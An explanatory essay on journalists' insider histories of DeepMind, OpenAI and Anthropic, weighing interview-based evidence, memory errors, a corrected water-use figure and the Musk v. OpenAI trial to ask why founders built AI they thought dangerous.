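# Insider histories of the frontier AI labs, and how they explain why developers built systems they thought dangerous

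## The labs, the histories and the question they share

Most insider accounts of how advanced AI was made concern three companies. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2015. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. People in the field use the term "frontier labs" for companies like these, which train the most capable general AI models of their time.

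Since 2021 journalists and other writers have published books and long magazine articles about these labs, drawing mainly on the testimony and papers of people who took part. These insider histories share the question of why several founders went ahead with a technology that they had said, early and in public, could do catastrophic harm. The publisher uses the sentence "They decided to build it anyway" to describe *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), one of the newest of the books, on NetGalley.

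### Three labs in sixteen years

Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a games developer and a neuroscientist before he founded DeepMind. He wanted to understand intelligence by building it, which took more money than London investors would give him. He got backing from Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, and then sold the company to Google. The reviewer in Digitopoly's *Book review* of the main DeepMind history finds it hard to imagine another path. (The review has 2013 for the sale; Google announced it in January 2014.)

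OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to act as a check on "more purely mercantile forces", according to the publisher's page for *Empire of AI* (Penguin Random House), a critical history of the company. Its 2015 founding statement promised work "free from financial obligations". A writer in the Taipei Times (2025) set that phrase beside the roughly $13 billion that Microsoft had since invested.

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Amodei joined in 2016 and became one of the key figures behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*. He and his co-founders left in late 2020 over safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal account in Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI* also attributes the split to personal grievances and a struggle over power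 and credit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind |
| January 2014 | Google announces its purchase of DeepMind |
| December 2015 | Altman, Musk and others launch OpenAI as a nonprofit |
| March 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo program beats Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, 4 to 1 |
| 2019 | OpenAI sets up a profit-making arm and Microsoft invests $1 billion |
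| 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3; late in the year the Amodeis and several colleagues leave |
| 2021 | The departed group founds Anthropic |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with its other main AI group to form Google DeepMind |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who is back as chief executive within a week |
| October 2024 | Hassabis shares the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins |
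| September 2026 | Altman rules out a stock-market listing for OpenAI in 2026 |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq exchange |

Altman attributed OpenAI's delay in going public partly to "what is going to be required for safety and alignment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Two months later Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the offer price, Amodei and his six co-founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion, based on figures in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Nobody held such a stake in 2021, so the listing is weak evidence about why the seven left OpenAI, though it is better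 evidence about the pressures on them now.

### AGI, scaling and existential risk

The labs' stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The term dates from 1997, according to *The AGI Mythology*, a critical essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power. People disagree about the exact definition. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Bishop (2025), *AI will kill us/save us*. Kevin Roose, the journalist who wrote *The AGI Chronicles*, sets a much lower bar. In a CBS News interview, *Kevin Roose on AI*, he asked only for a system as intelligent, honest and reliable as a random stranger, and he thinks it already exists. Systems could meet these two definitions years apart, so a claim that a lab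 is close to AGI means little unless one knows which definition is meant.

Scaling turned this goal from a fringe ambition into an industrial programme. Scaling a language model means increasing its size, training data and computing power, with little change to its design. The model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and researchers assumed that a model forced to become very good at this would have to develop "a rich understanding of the world" (Roose, quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 2026).

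In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, including Amodei, published measurements showing that a model's prediction error *L* fell with its number of adjustable parameters *N* roughly as $L \propto N^{-0.076}$, as long as data and computing power did not run short. Since $10^{-0.076}$ is about 0.84, a model ten times larger had about 16% less error, and another tenfold increase cut the remaining error by the same proportion.

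That curve matters to the history for two reasons. It was smooth, so a lab could forecast a larger model's average error before paying to train it, though this fell far short of forecasting what the model would be able to do. And each equal proportional improvement required multiplying the budget, which put the work beyond any ordinary charity or university. By late 2026 Anthropic had nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, by The Korea Times' count, and OpenAI had around $750 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Anyone who wanted to stay at the frontier, for whatever reason, had to raise money on that scale or work for someone who could.

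The founders did not all have the same faith in scaling. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises Roose's view, drawing on the book and on interviews, as being that Altman's faith in scaling was unshakable and Hassabis was deeply sceptical. Hassabis had expected scientists to develop AI in a lab, overseen by other scientists and world leaders, and to show it to the public only after solving the big problems.

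An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other disaster that would permanently cut off humanity's future. Besides AI, the usual examples are nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The case for taking such risks seriously rests on expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, in a world of eight billion people, faces an expected loss of 80 million lives before counting any future generations. A person can therefore treat the danger as the most important problem in the world while thinking that it will probably not happen. This reduces much of the apparent contradiction in the founders' behaviour but does not remove it, because even a 1% chance of killing everyone is a strange risk to take voluntarily.

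### What the founders had named

Legg spoke first, in June 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old. He told an interviewer on the online forum LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century. When asked about the odds of human extinction soon after human-level AI arrived, he said they might be 5% or might be 50%, and that he did not think anybody had a good estimate.

Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. The launch post of 11 December 2015, which the AI Now Institute quotes, was milder. It said of human-level AI that it was hard to imagine "how much it could damage society if built or used incorrectly". The same sentence promised equally large benefits and did not mention extinction.

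Anthropic's founders gave safety as their reason for leaving OpenAI, so their departure is part of the evidence. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei's message on the day of the listing named misuse, economic disruption and the loss of control over increasingly powerful systems as dangers. The message shows that he was still raising the subject in 2026, after the company went public, but it can't show what he believed in 2021.

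A known risk here means one that the builders had named before the decision in question, with no agreed probability. The risk of a drug or an aircraft part can be estimated from past failures, but there are no past cases of AGI to count. Fifteen years after Legg's answer, the numbers are still personal guesses. Roose told CBS News that he would say about 10% if pressed, roughly the median among the AI researchers he knows. He added that he had often found people's private figures to be much higher than their public ones.

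Founders may also have named a risk without believing in it. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of catastrophe and talk of salvation both present AI as supremely powerful, which suits the companies selling it. Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, found quasi-religious movements around both ideas at OpenAI. In an interview with Scientific American, *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she said it was really hard to tell whether Altman was a believer or merely found such beliefs useful. Roose, by contrast, calls Amodei's fear genuine and long-standing. The dated statements do not show whether the founders believed their own warnings, but they do rule out the defence that the founders had never considered the possibility of catastrophe.

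### The histories

Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, published *Genius Makers* in March 2021, before ChatGPT and in the year Anthropic was founded. He follows about a dozen researchers as neural networks, the technique behind today's models, move from the margins of academia into Google and Facebook. In a passage quoted in a review, Metz says the book is about "the people building" AI rather than the technology. His story is about a few stubborn scientists and the companies that fought to hire them. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) focuses on Altman and Hassabis. Olson argues that both set out to build AGI for everyone's benefit but ended up adding to the power of Microsoft and Google. *The Scaling Era* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Gavin Leech, is an oral history that arranges Patel's interviews by theme and treats scaling as the idea that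 defines the period.

OpenAI has attracted the most hostile of the accounts. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao argues that the industry's idea of success demands so much computing power, data, energy and cheap labour that it has opened a new age of empire, with room for only a handful of companies. That summary comes from the publisher's page, but her reporting supports it in one respect, since she went to Kenya to meet the contract workers who helped build OpenAI's content filters. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), portrays him as a gifted dealmaker with great faith in technological progress who moved too fast for some people around him. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation in The New Yorker into whether people could trust him.

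*The Infinity Machine* (March 2026) is Sebastian Mallaby's account of Hassabis and his company, DeepMind. According to the publisher's text on the Council on Foreign Relations' page for the book, its central claim is that inventors believe they control their technology when often the technology controls them. Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* followed on 6 October 2026 and covers all three labs from 2015 onwards. He presents the race as this century's equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Kirkus Reviews quotes his conclusion that "we are running out of time to align them with our values".

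Blurbs and reviews are decent evidence of what an author set out to argue, but poor evidence that the argument succeeds. Some also contain errors. The Kirkus review expands AGI as "artificial generative intelligence", and the otherwise attentive Digitopoly reviewer repeatedly calls Mallaby's book *The Infinite Machine* instead of *The Infinity Machine*.

The same reviewer asks why anyone would pursue AGI at all, a question that underlies all of these books. *Obsolete*, another book of autumn 2026, includes a blunter version in its list of questions: why are people building something they say is so dangerous?

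### Four answers

These explanations are compatible. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to a book that argues for halting the race, describes a hypothetical engineer who expects everyone to die but thinks that quitting would barely change the odds, and so may as well take the salary and the status. The engineer's belief about what rivals will do and the financial motive support each other, and the engineer could honestly cite either to an interviewer.

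On the pre-emption argument, dangerous AI will come anyway, so careful people should build it first.

On the discovery explanation, the developers continued because they wanted to find out whether it could be done.

On the interest explanation, money, power or status drove the decisions, and talk of safety served as the justification.

On the self-deception explanation, the developers continued because they never let the danger they described become real to them.

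## How interviews are turned into history

Most of the evidence for choosing between those four explanations comes from interviews. A founder may tell a writer, years later, why he built a system, and a former colleague may tell the same writer that the founder had other reasons. Journalists have a fairly settled routine for turning such accounts into a story: they get access, agree on terms, interview, cross-check, write scenes, ask the subject for comment and check the facts. Errors can enter at any stage, and readers can catch only some of them.

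### Access and terms

A lab can refuse to cooperate. Hao was one of the few journalists to get inside OpenAI, according to Scientific American, and she wrote the first major profile of the company, for MIT Technology Review. The profile was harsh, and OpenAI would not speak to her for the next three years, according to *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025). When she was working on *Empire of AI*, the company's communications team invited her to interview employees at its headquarters, then withdrew the invitation. Altman would not talk to her either. She interviewed more than 90 current and former executives and employees without the company's help, and used memos and messages from Slack, a workplace chat program, to support what they told her. Other reporters who depend on a lab for interviews can see that she lost access after publishing a harsh profile.

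People who work at a lab can still talk to journalists when the lab officially refuses to. Roose told his researcher Jasmine Sun that he sometimes hears people he texts with regularly rail against journalists on podcasts (Sun, *media training (ft. kevin roose)*). Much of what outsiders know about the labs comes through private conversations like these.

Writer and source then have to agree on how the writer may use the conversation. By newspaper convention, everything is on the record, with the speaker's name attached, unless they agree otherwise beforehand. Sun says young founders often don't know this, talk too freely and feel betrayed when they see the article. Roose reversed the convention for *The AGI Chronicles*. He told potential sources in his newsletter that all conversations would be on background by default, meaning he could use what they said but would not name them.

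Someone who holds shares in a lab, or has signed a confidentiality agreement with it, takes a risk by criticising it under their own name. But when a source is anonymous, the reader can't tell whether the speaker was in the room, has since joined a competitor or has a grudge. A description such as "a person who attended the meeting" shows only that the speaker was there.

### Interviewing and cross-checking

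Roose explained how he checks a witness's account with an example from his earlier reporting on YouTube and political extremism. He wanted to tell the story through one person, and found Caleb Cain, a liberal whom the site's videos had drawn to the far right. Because people's memories of what they have watched are unreliable, Roose asked for Cain's entire viewing history, and Cain sent it.

For the AI book, Roose asked insiders for similar material, including photographs, Slack threads and custom paperclips. (Paperclips are an old joke in the field, after a thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole world into them.) He also told Sun that this approach is limited because people tidy up their records once they know a reporter wants them. He gave the example of a magazine series in which well-known people listed everything they ate. Their reported diets became suspiciously healthy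 once the series was popular.

When no record exists, writers usually check an account by finding a second witness. How much this helps depends on how independent the witnesses are. Suppose each of five people has a one-in-five chance of misremembering whether a proposal was serious. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. If four of them are repeating what the fifth told them, the chance is still one in five. Real witnesses fall somewhere between these cases, and colleagues who have spent years discussing the same quarrel are probably closer to the second.

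People who discuss an event can pick up details from each other's accounts and later report them as their own memories. In *Memory Conformity* (2003), Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan showed pairs of people films of the same event from different angles, so that each person saw some details the other could not. Of those who then discussed the event, 71% later reported at least one detail they could only have got from their partner. These conversations lasted minutes, whereas the people who left OpenAI together in 2020 have worked together ever since and so have had far more time to influence each other's memories.

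### The projects compared

| Work | People or interviews | Dealings with the main subject | What this access favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, *The AGI Chronicles* | More than 150 insiders | Access to all three labs, by default on background | Private detail from speakers whom readers can't assess |
| Hao, *Empire of AI* | About 300 interviews with about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff | OpenAI and Altman declined | Dissenters, former staff and people outside the labs |
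| Mallaby, *The Infinity Machine* | More than 30 hours with Hassabis, plus rivals, mentors and an estranged co-founder | Hassabis cooperated at length | The founder's own account of his motives |
| Farrow and Marantz, *The New Yorker* | More than 100 people | Altman gave repeated interviews | Specific accusations set beside his answers |
| Hagey, *The Optimist* | More than 250 interviews | Altman took part, after early reluctance | Family, upbringing and character as explanations |
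| Metz, *Genius Makers* | More than 400 people over eight years of reporting | Many of the leading researchers spoke to him | Researchers' views from before ChatGPT |

These totals are rough. On NetGalley, Roose's publisher gives a figure of more than 150 interviews with insiders, while the bookseller Adlibris describes "hundreds of interviews" in its listing for *AGI Chronicles*. The 150 interviews could also have involved far fewer than 150 people. The figure for Farrow and Marantz, a dozen or more interviews with Altman over an 18-month investigation, comes from StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*, a machine-generated summary that misspells Marantz's name, so it needs some caution.

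Hao's count is the most informative because she gives the number of interviews as well as the number of people. A passage from her book in C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence* gives "over 300 interviews with around 260 people". That allows for only about 40 repeat interviews, so she interviewed at least 220 or so of her sources just once. Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, adds that about 40 of Hao's sources came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the data company Scale AI. Together with the OpenAI group, they make up about half the total. Many of the others were people the industry affects from a distance, such as data workers in Kenya and water activists in Chile. Mallaby instead returned to one founder for more than thirty hours of interviews. Hao's approach is better for finding out what a company did to people,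 and Mallaby's for finding out how its founder thinks, or at least how he describes his thinking.

### A scene from December 2020

Interviews are most persuasive, and hardest to check, when a writer turns them into a scene. An excerpt from Roose's book, published in The Atlantic in September 2026, is about the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic. 龙 retells the excerpt in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, for the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

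In that retelling, OpenAI holds a video call for all its staff in December 2020. In the last minutes Jack Clark, then the head of policy, types "I love you all" into the chat. Seven screens go black because OpenAI has removed the seven departing employees from the call. It also cancels their email and Slack accounts and remotely locks their laptops.

A reader can confirm the departure without Roose, because OpenAI announced on its blog on 29 December 2020 that Amodei was leaving with several colleagues. Clark's message is harder to confirm because the reader has only the retelling. A screenshot would settle the matter, and inventing the message would be risky because everyone on the call could have seen it. Very few people had direct knowledge of the locked laptops, mainly the seven and whoever ran OpenAI's computer systems.

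Only the people who left would have seen their own screens go black, while colleagues who stayed would have seen seven faces vanish from a call that carried on. The detail probably came from one of the seven, or from someone who had heard the story from them, and the seven now have a company whose reputation depends partly on how they left. The scene may still be true, but employers routinely cut off the accounts of departing staff, and the same facts in a different order would read as an ordinary last day at work.

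The same excerpt contains a claim with much better support. Roose reports, citing five people who knew of it, that in 2017 Brockman and Sutskever worked out a "Countries Plan", under which OpenAI would raise money by auctioning rights to its future AGI technology to governments. One person who heard a presentation of the plan described it to him, and he quotes a December 2017 email in which Amodei objected that it would worsen an arms race.

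OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The spokesperson thus conceded that some discussion of governments took place, but disputed what it amounted to. Readers who distrust all five unnamed people still have the email and this partial admission as evidence.

Farrow and Marantz also wrote about a "country plan", which they discuss in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). The two investigations may have relied on the same few people, in which case they corroborate each other less strongly than they appear to. When sources are anonymous, nobody outside the two reporting teams can tell.

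### What happens to a memory in five years

Reconstructed dialogue has been checked against recordings in at least one case. John Dean, Richard Nixon's White House counsel, gave the Senate's Watergate committee detailed accounts of conversations that Nixon had taped. In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with transcripts of the tapes. For one important meeting in September 1972, almost none of the remarks Dean attributed to Nixon were on the tape. Dean had also exaggerated his own role. But he was right on the most important point, that Nixon knew about the cover-up and approved of it.

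Remembered conversations from inside the labs probably deserve the same treatment. When several people recall a quarrel between Amodei and Altman, it very likely happened and was probably about roughly what they say. The exact words they quote are weak evidence unless they come from a message or a recording.

Hindsight can also distort people's memories of what they expected. In "I Knew It Would Happen" (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the odds of various outcomes before Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow. Later they asked the students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it higher odds than they had. A researcher who in 2019 gave large language models about a one-in-four chance of success may sincerely recall, after ChatGPT, having been fairly sure that they would succeed. Researchers may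 likewise overestimate how worried they were at the time.

This matters here because whether a risk was "known" depends on what the builders believed at the time. Metz has an advantage on this point over every later author, since he finished before ChatGPT, when nobody he interviewed knew how the story would turn out. Roose seems alert to the problem, at least in his own case. When Sun suggested that a theme ran through all his books, Roose replied that he would be imposing any such storyline afterwards, since he had not experienced his career that way. Founders have less reason to reject a flattering storyline, particularly one in which they foresaw everything.

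Oral historians answer the charge that memory is unreliable by arguing that mistakes can be evidence too. Alessandro Portelli's *The Death of Luigi Trastulli* (1991) is the standard example. Police killed Trastulli, a young Italian steelworker, in 1949 at a protest against NATO. When Portelli interviewed people in his town decades later, many placed the death in 1953, during street fighting over mass layoffs. Portelli concluded that they had moved it to the event that meant most to them. If OpenAI's former staff dated their loss of trust in Altman to different years, the differences might be evidence of what each of them had wanted the company to be. This is a good use of faulty testimony, but historians need a reliable date from another source to measure the error against.

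### Leavers, rivals and reasons

People generally talk more freely about an organisation after they leave it. But until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers threatened departing employees with the loss of vested shares unless they promised never to disparage the company, so some of those who knew most had a strong financial reason to keep quiet or stay anonymous. Many former employees also joined or founded competitors, so the best-informed critics are often commercial rivals. Excluding these rivals would remove most of the eyewitnesses to the company's early disputes.

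Hao told Hendrix that whether her sources loved or hated Altman depended on whether they shared his vision. Those who did considered him the greatest asset they could have, and those who didn't considered him the greatest threat. If she is right, the number of favourable and unfavourable sources in any portrait of Altman mostly reflects how many people from each camp agreed to talk.

Testimony about motives is biased in a fairly predictable direction. People asked why they built something dangerous tend to give the most respectable reason they honestly can. "Someone worse would have built it" sounds better than "I wanted to see if it would work", and both sound much better than "I wanted to be important". The same people are much quicker to cite money and power when asked about a rival. According to 龙's account of the excerpt, Amodei thought Brockman power-hungry and Altman a two-faced manipulator.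 Interviews with founders will therefore make the pre-emption argument look more common than it was, and interviews with their enemies will do the same for self-interest. This can happen without anyone lying, and more interviews of the same kind won't correct it.

### How close is too close

Hendrix opened his interview with Hao by quoting the law professor Tim Wu, who had praised her book as a corrective to technology journalism that "rarely leaves Silicon Valley". Wu was implying that reporters who live among their subjects come to see the world as they do. Sun told Roose that his books involve getting to know people and making friends with them. She also admitted that AI had begun to take over her own conversations, including podcast episodes meant to be about something else. She called this "brain worms" and said she had not expected it to happen to her.

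Roose told CBS News that a "neutral accounting" of the period was missing, and that it was not his place to accept or reject Amodei's argument for building AI. Yet he takes Amodei to be sincere. After a decade of covering the field, he may well be right. But vouching for Amodei's sincerity isn't neutral when readers are deciding between the pre-emption argument and the interest explanation, because the two differ in large part over whether developers are sincere.

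Mallaby goes further and writes that Hassabis's goal is "scientific enlightenment, not money or power". The line is quoted on the book's page at CFR, the think tank where Mallaby is a senior fellow. Thirty hours of conversation could show that Hassabis talks about science with more passion than about money. They are weaker evidence that power did not move him, because a person who wanted power for good purposes would probably talk about those purposes. Mallaby also interviewed Hassabis's rivals and the co-founder Hassabis fell out with, which is the right way to check. His verdict on motive should count for more where those witnesses agree with it.

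Distance from the labs causes problems too. Hao told Hendrix that she first wanted to write about the AI industry as a new form of empire, an idea she had developed in a series of articles in 2021. She then chose to centre the story on OpenAI and began the insider reporting. Her thesis therefore came before most of the evidence about OpenAI, and a writer with a thesis more easily notices facts that fit it. A sensible reader allows for both writers' leanings, trusting Hao more when she reports something favourable to OpenAI and Mallaby more when he reports something unfavourable to Hassabis.

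Sun also put it to Roose that telling a large story through one striking person means picking unrepresentative cases. Roose accepted the risk. He said that accurate information was essential, but that people have to feel an issue before they will attend to it. He traced this belief partly to his mother, a sociologist who interviewed survivors of the atomic bombings in Japan and thought that meeting one survivor conveyed more than any statistic about the blast. This is a good argument about how to hold readers, but it does not help explain causes, because a typical engineer who stayed for the salary and the interesting work may explain more than a founder with a theory of history.

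### Why collect it at all

Roose's main defence is that there would otherwise be no record. He writes that people in the industry communicate through auto-deleting Signal chats and at house parties, and that nobody seems to be writing anything down. He asks readers to imagine having no records from the time of the Apollo programme or the Manhattan Project. If the decision-makers' messages have been deleted, a writer who waits for the archives to open will find much of the evidence missing.

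This is a strong reason to interview people now. Memories fade and people settle into fixed versions of their stories, so an imperfect interview in 2025 is worth more than a better-planned one in 2045. It is a weaker reason to believe any particular claim in the interviews. Roose also overstates the loss somewhat, since plenty of writing has survived, including the 2017 email in his own excerpt and the private papers that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

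The background terms also work against the purpose. Oral historians commonly deposit recordings in an archive, with the speaker's consent and sometimes sealed for many years, so that others can hear the question as well as the answer. A journalist's background interviews normally stay in the journalist's files. *The Scaling Era* draws on Patel's interviews, which are public in full, so anyone can check whether an edited passage is fair to the speaker. But people interviewed in public say only what they are willing to say in front of their employers and investors.

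### A thousandfold error

Before publication, a careful writer sends each subject the claims that concern them and asks for a response, as was done with OpenAI for The Atlantic's excerpt. The next step is fact-checking. The New Yorker employs checkers who go back to sources and documents independently of the reporter. Book publishers mostly leave checking to the author, who has to pay for any outside help.

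The best-documented mistake in these histories is in Hao's chapter on the environment. She wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile with about 88,000 residents, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's whole population. In her endnote, she took the 169 litres a second allowed for in Google's filing, which is 5,329,584,000 litres a year, and divided it by a water authority's figure for the district in 2019, 5,097,946 litres, to get 1,045.

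A reader, Andy Masley, instead divided the district's supposed consumption among 88,000 people and got about 0.2 litres each a day, less than anyone needs to drink to stay alive. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) guessed that somebody had recorded cubic metres as litres, which would make the figure for the district's use a thousand times too small.

Hao (2025) confirmed in December that Masley was right, explaining that the Chilean government document had labelled its figures with the wrong unit. With the unit corrected, the data centre could use 1.045 times as much water as the residents. She credited Masley, accepted that a sense-check of the numbers would have caught the mistake, and sent her publisher a replacement sentence. She also corrected her forecast that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year worldwide by 2027. The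 study behind it gave that range for water withdrawn, most of which returns to its source, and its figure for water consumed was about a tenth as large.

Masley and Hao still disagree about whether to use the permitted maximum of 169 litres a second. Masley objects that a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used only about a fifth of its allowance. Hao kept the maximum because researchers have not agreed on a discount and because companies can ask for more later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought 48% more water for three existing data centres. Her corrected wording, that the centre "could use" this much, is defensible, but it would be clearer if it said that this is an upper limit. Undark (2025) points out that even the corrected figure is a lot of water for a country in a long drought. Google halted the project in 2024, after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate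 change on the local aquifer.

The mistake came from an official document, the kind of evidence meant to check interviews, rather than from a bad memory or a biased source. Hao had already repeated the figure aloud to Hendrix in May 2025. A stranger could find the mistake because she had printed her calculations in an endnote. Readers cannot check a conversation on background in the same way.

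## What private documents and the Musk v. OpenAI trial added

A document written at the time can supply fixed wording, a date and a named author, which a background interview can't. On New Year's Day 2018 Brockman, now OpenAI's president, emailed Musk that it was "an honor to work alongside you". Eight weeks earlier he had written in his private journal that "the true answer is that we want him out". Both texts became public because Musk sued OpenAI.

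Brockman's journal entry is better evidence of how he felt about Musk in late 2017 than an interview today would be, because the quarrel and the lawsuit would colour his answers. When he wrote the entry, he did not yet know how things would turn out, and he had little reason to expect a reader. The New Year email is just as old but is much weaker evidence, because he was writing to a powerful donor. Altman could also be effusive with Musk. In February 2023 he texted Musk, "You're my hero," before complaining about his public attacks on OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

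Private papers can also mislead, partly because the people who release them choose which ones to release. After Musk first sued in 2024, OpenAI published a selection of his old emails, which Fortune (2024) took as proof that he had endorsed its fundraising. In one he wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it". *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (The Verge, 2026) dates that email to December 2018, ten months after Musk left the board. He was telling Altman that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside DeepMind without a dramatic change. The email shows that Musk thought OpenAI needed billions, but it is poor evidence that he approved of how OpenAI later raised them.

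Even a neutral reader can take a quotation from these documents out of context. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that, during the founders' talks of 2017, Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow". The phrase comes from an early 2018 email by Andrej Karpathy, a researcher whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla. Musk forwarded the email with his approval, so the judge had the gist right but the author and the year wrong.

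People also write for effect in diaries. They try out excuses, exaggerate a bad mood or imagine how an enemy will describe them. And some people write down far more than others, so comparing founders by their private papers tends to make the one who kept a journal look the most calculating.

### The case and its verdict

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case in June, and sued again in federal court that August. He and his AI company, xAI, eventually brought 26 claims against OpenAI and its leaders, ranging from breach of contract to racketeering. OpenAI (2025) listed 13 claims that the judge had already dismissed and asked her to throw out the rest without a trial.

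The most important surviving claim was breach of charitable trust. Musk argued that he had given OpenAI about $38 million on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and that Altman and Brockman broke those terms by building a business. OpenAI replied that he had attached no such conditions. In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring during the case. She called whether a trust had ever existed a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and noted evidence that Musk himself had considered converting OpenAI to a for-profit.

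Most of the case's value to historians came from discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Much of this material stayed secret at first. OpenAI blacked out long passages in the public version of its 2025 motion, including parts of its account of how the founders planned to fund the lab. Brockman's journal was still under seal in January 2026, as the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) noted, so the public first read it in the passages the judge quoted.

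The judge quoted the notes to explain why the case needed a trial. At that stage a judge has to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side resisting dismissal, here Musk's. She wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". In an email quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff claimed that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances, but the judge had found only that a jury could reasonably decide either way.

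The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Jurors heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses and received hundreds of exhibits, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Musk wanted the defendants to give up $134 billion. Three claims reached the jury: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, both against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and aiding the breach, against Microsoft.

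On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once. Depending on the claim, the deadlines excluded harm before August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, called the decision technical. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, welcomed it but acknowledged that it had not settled whether his clients had stayed true to the mission. Musk said he would appeal.

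The verdict is therefore very weak evidence about motive. A fraud claim would have required jurors to decide what Altman and Brockman knew and intended, but the three claims they considered did not include fraud. The verdict does count against Musk's account that he learned the extent of the change only in 2023. Altman had sent him the terms of the planned profit-making arm in August 2018, and Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, called it a "[p]retty plain vanilla for-profit structure". In September 2020, Musk posted that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

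Musk replied that Altman had never told him the details. The judge found no evidence that Altman had shared the cap on investors' profits, which OpenAI set above $250 billion, or told Musk that OpenAI had moved all its staff and nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Even if Musk knew about the business by 2019, he could still have been misled in 2017.

The trial was also unlikely to reveal much about the founders' views on catastrophe. Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not let Stuart Russell, a leading AI safety researcher who testified as an expert, use the word "extinction" before the jury, because she thought it would be prejudicial. Lawyers on both sides also had much more reason to search for messages about money and corporate structure than for messages about whether AI might kill people.

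### The 2017 fight over control

When Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, OpenAI said his departure would remove a potential conflict of interest with Tesla, which was doing more AI work. But Reed Albergotti reported in Semafor in 2023 that Musk had decided in early 2018 that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google, proposed to run it himself, and left when the other founders refused. After the trial, International Business Times Australia still dated the bid for control to early 2018.

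In interviews about *Empire of AI*, Hao says that Brockman and Sutskever first favoured Musk as chief executive of a new for-profit company, but changed their minds after Altman privately persuaded Brockman that Musk was too unpredictable.

The emails released at trial show two separate quarrels among the founders. They fought over control of a planned company in August and September 2017, then argued about Tesla and money that winter.

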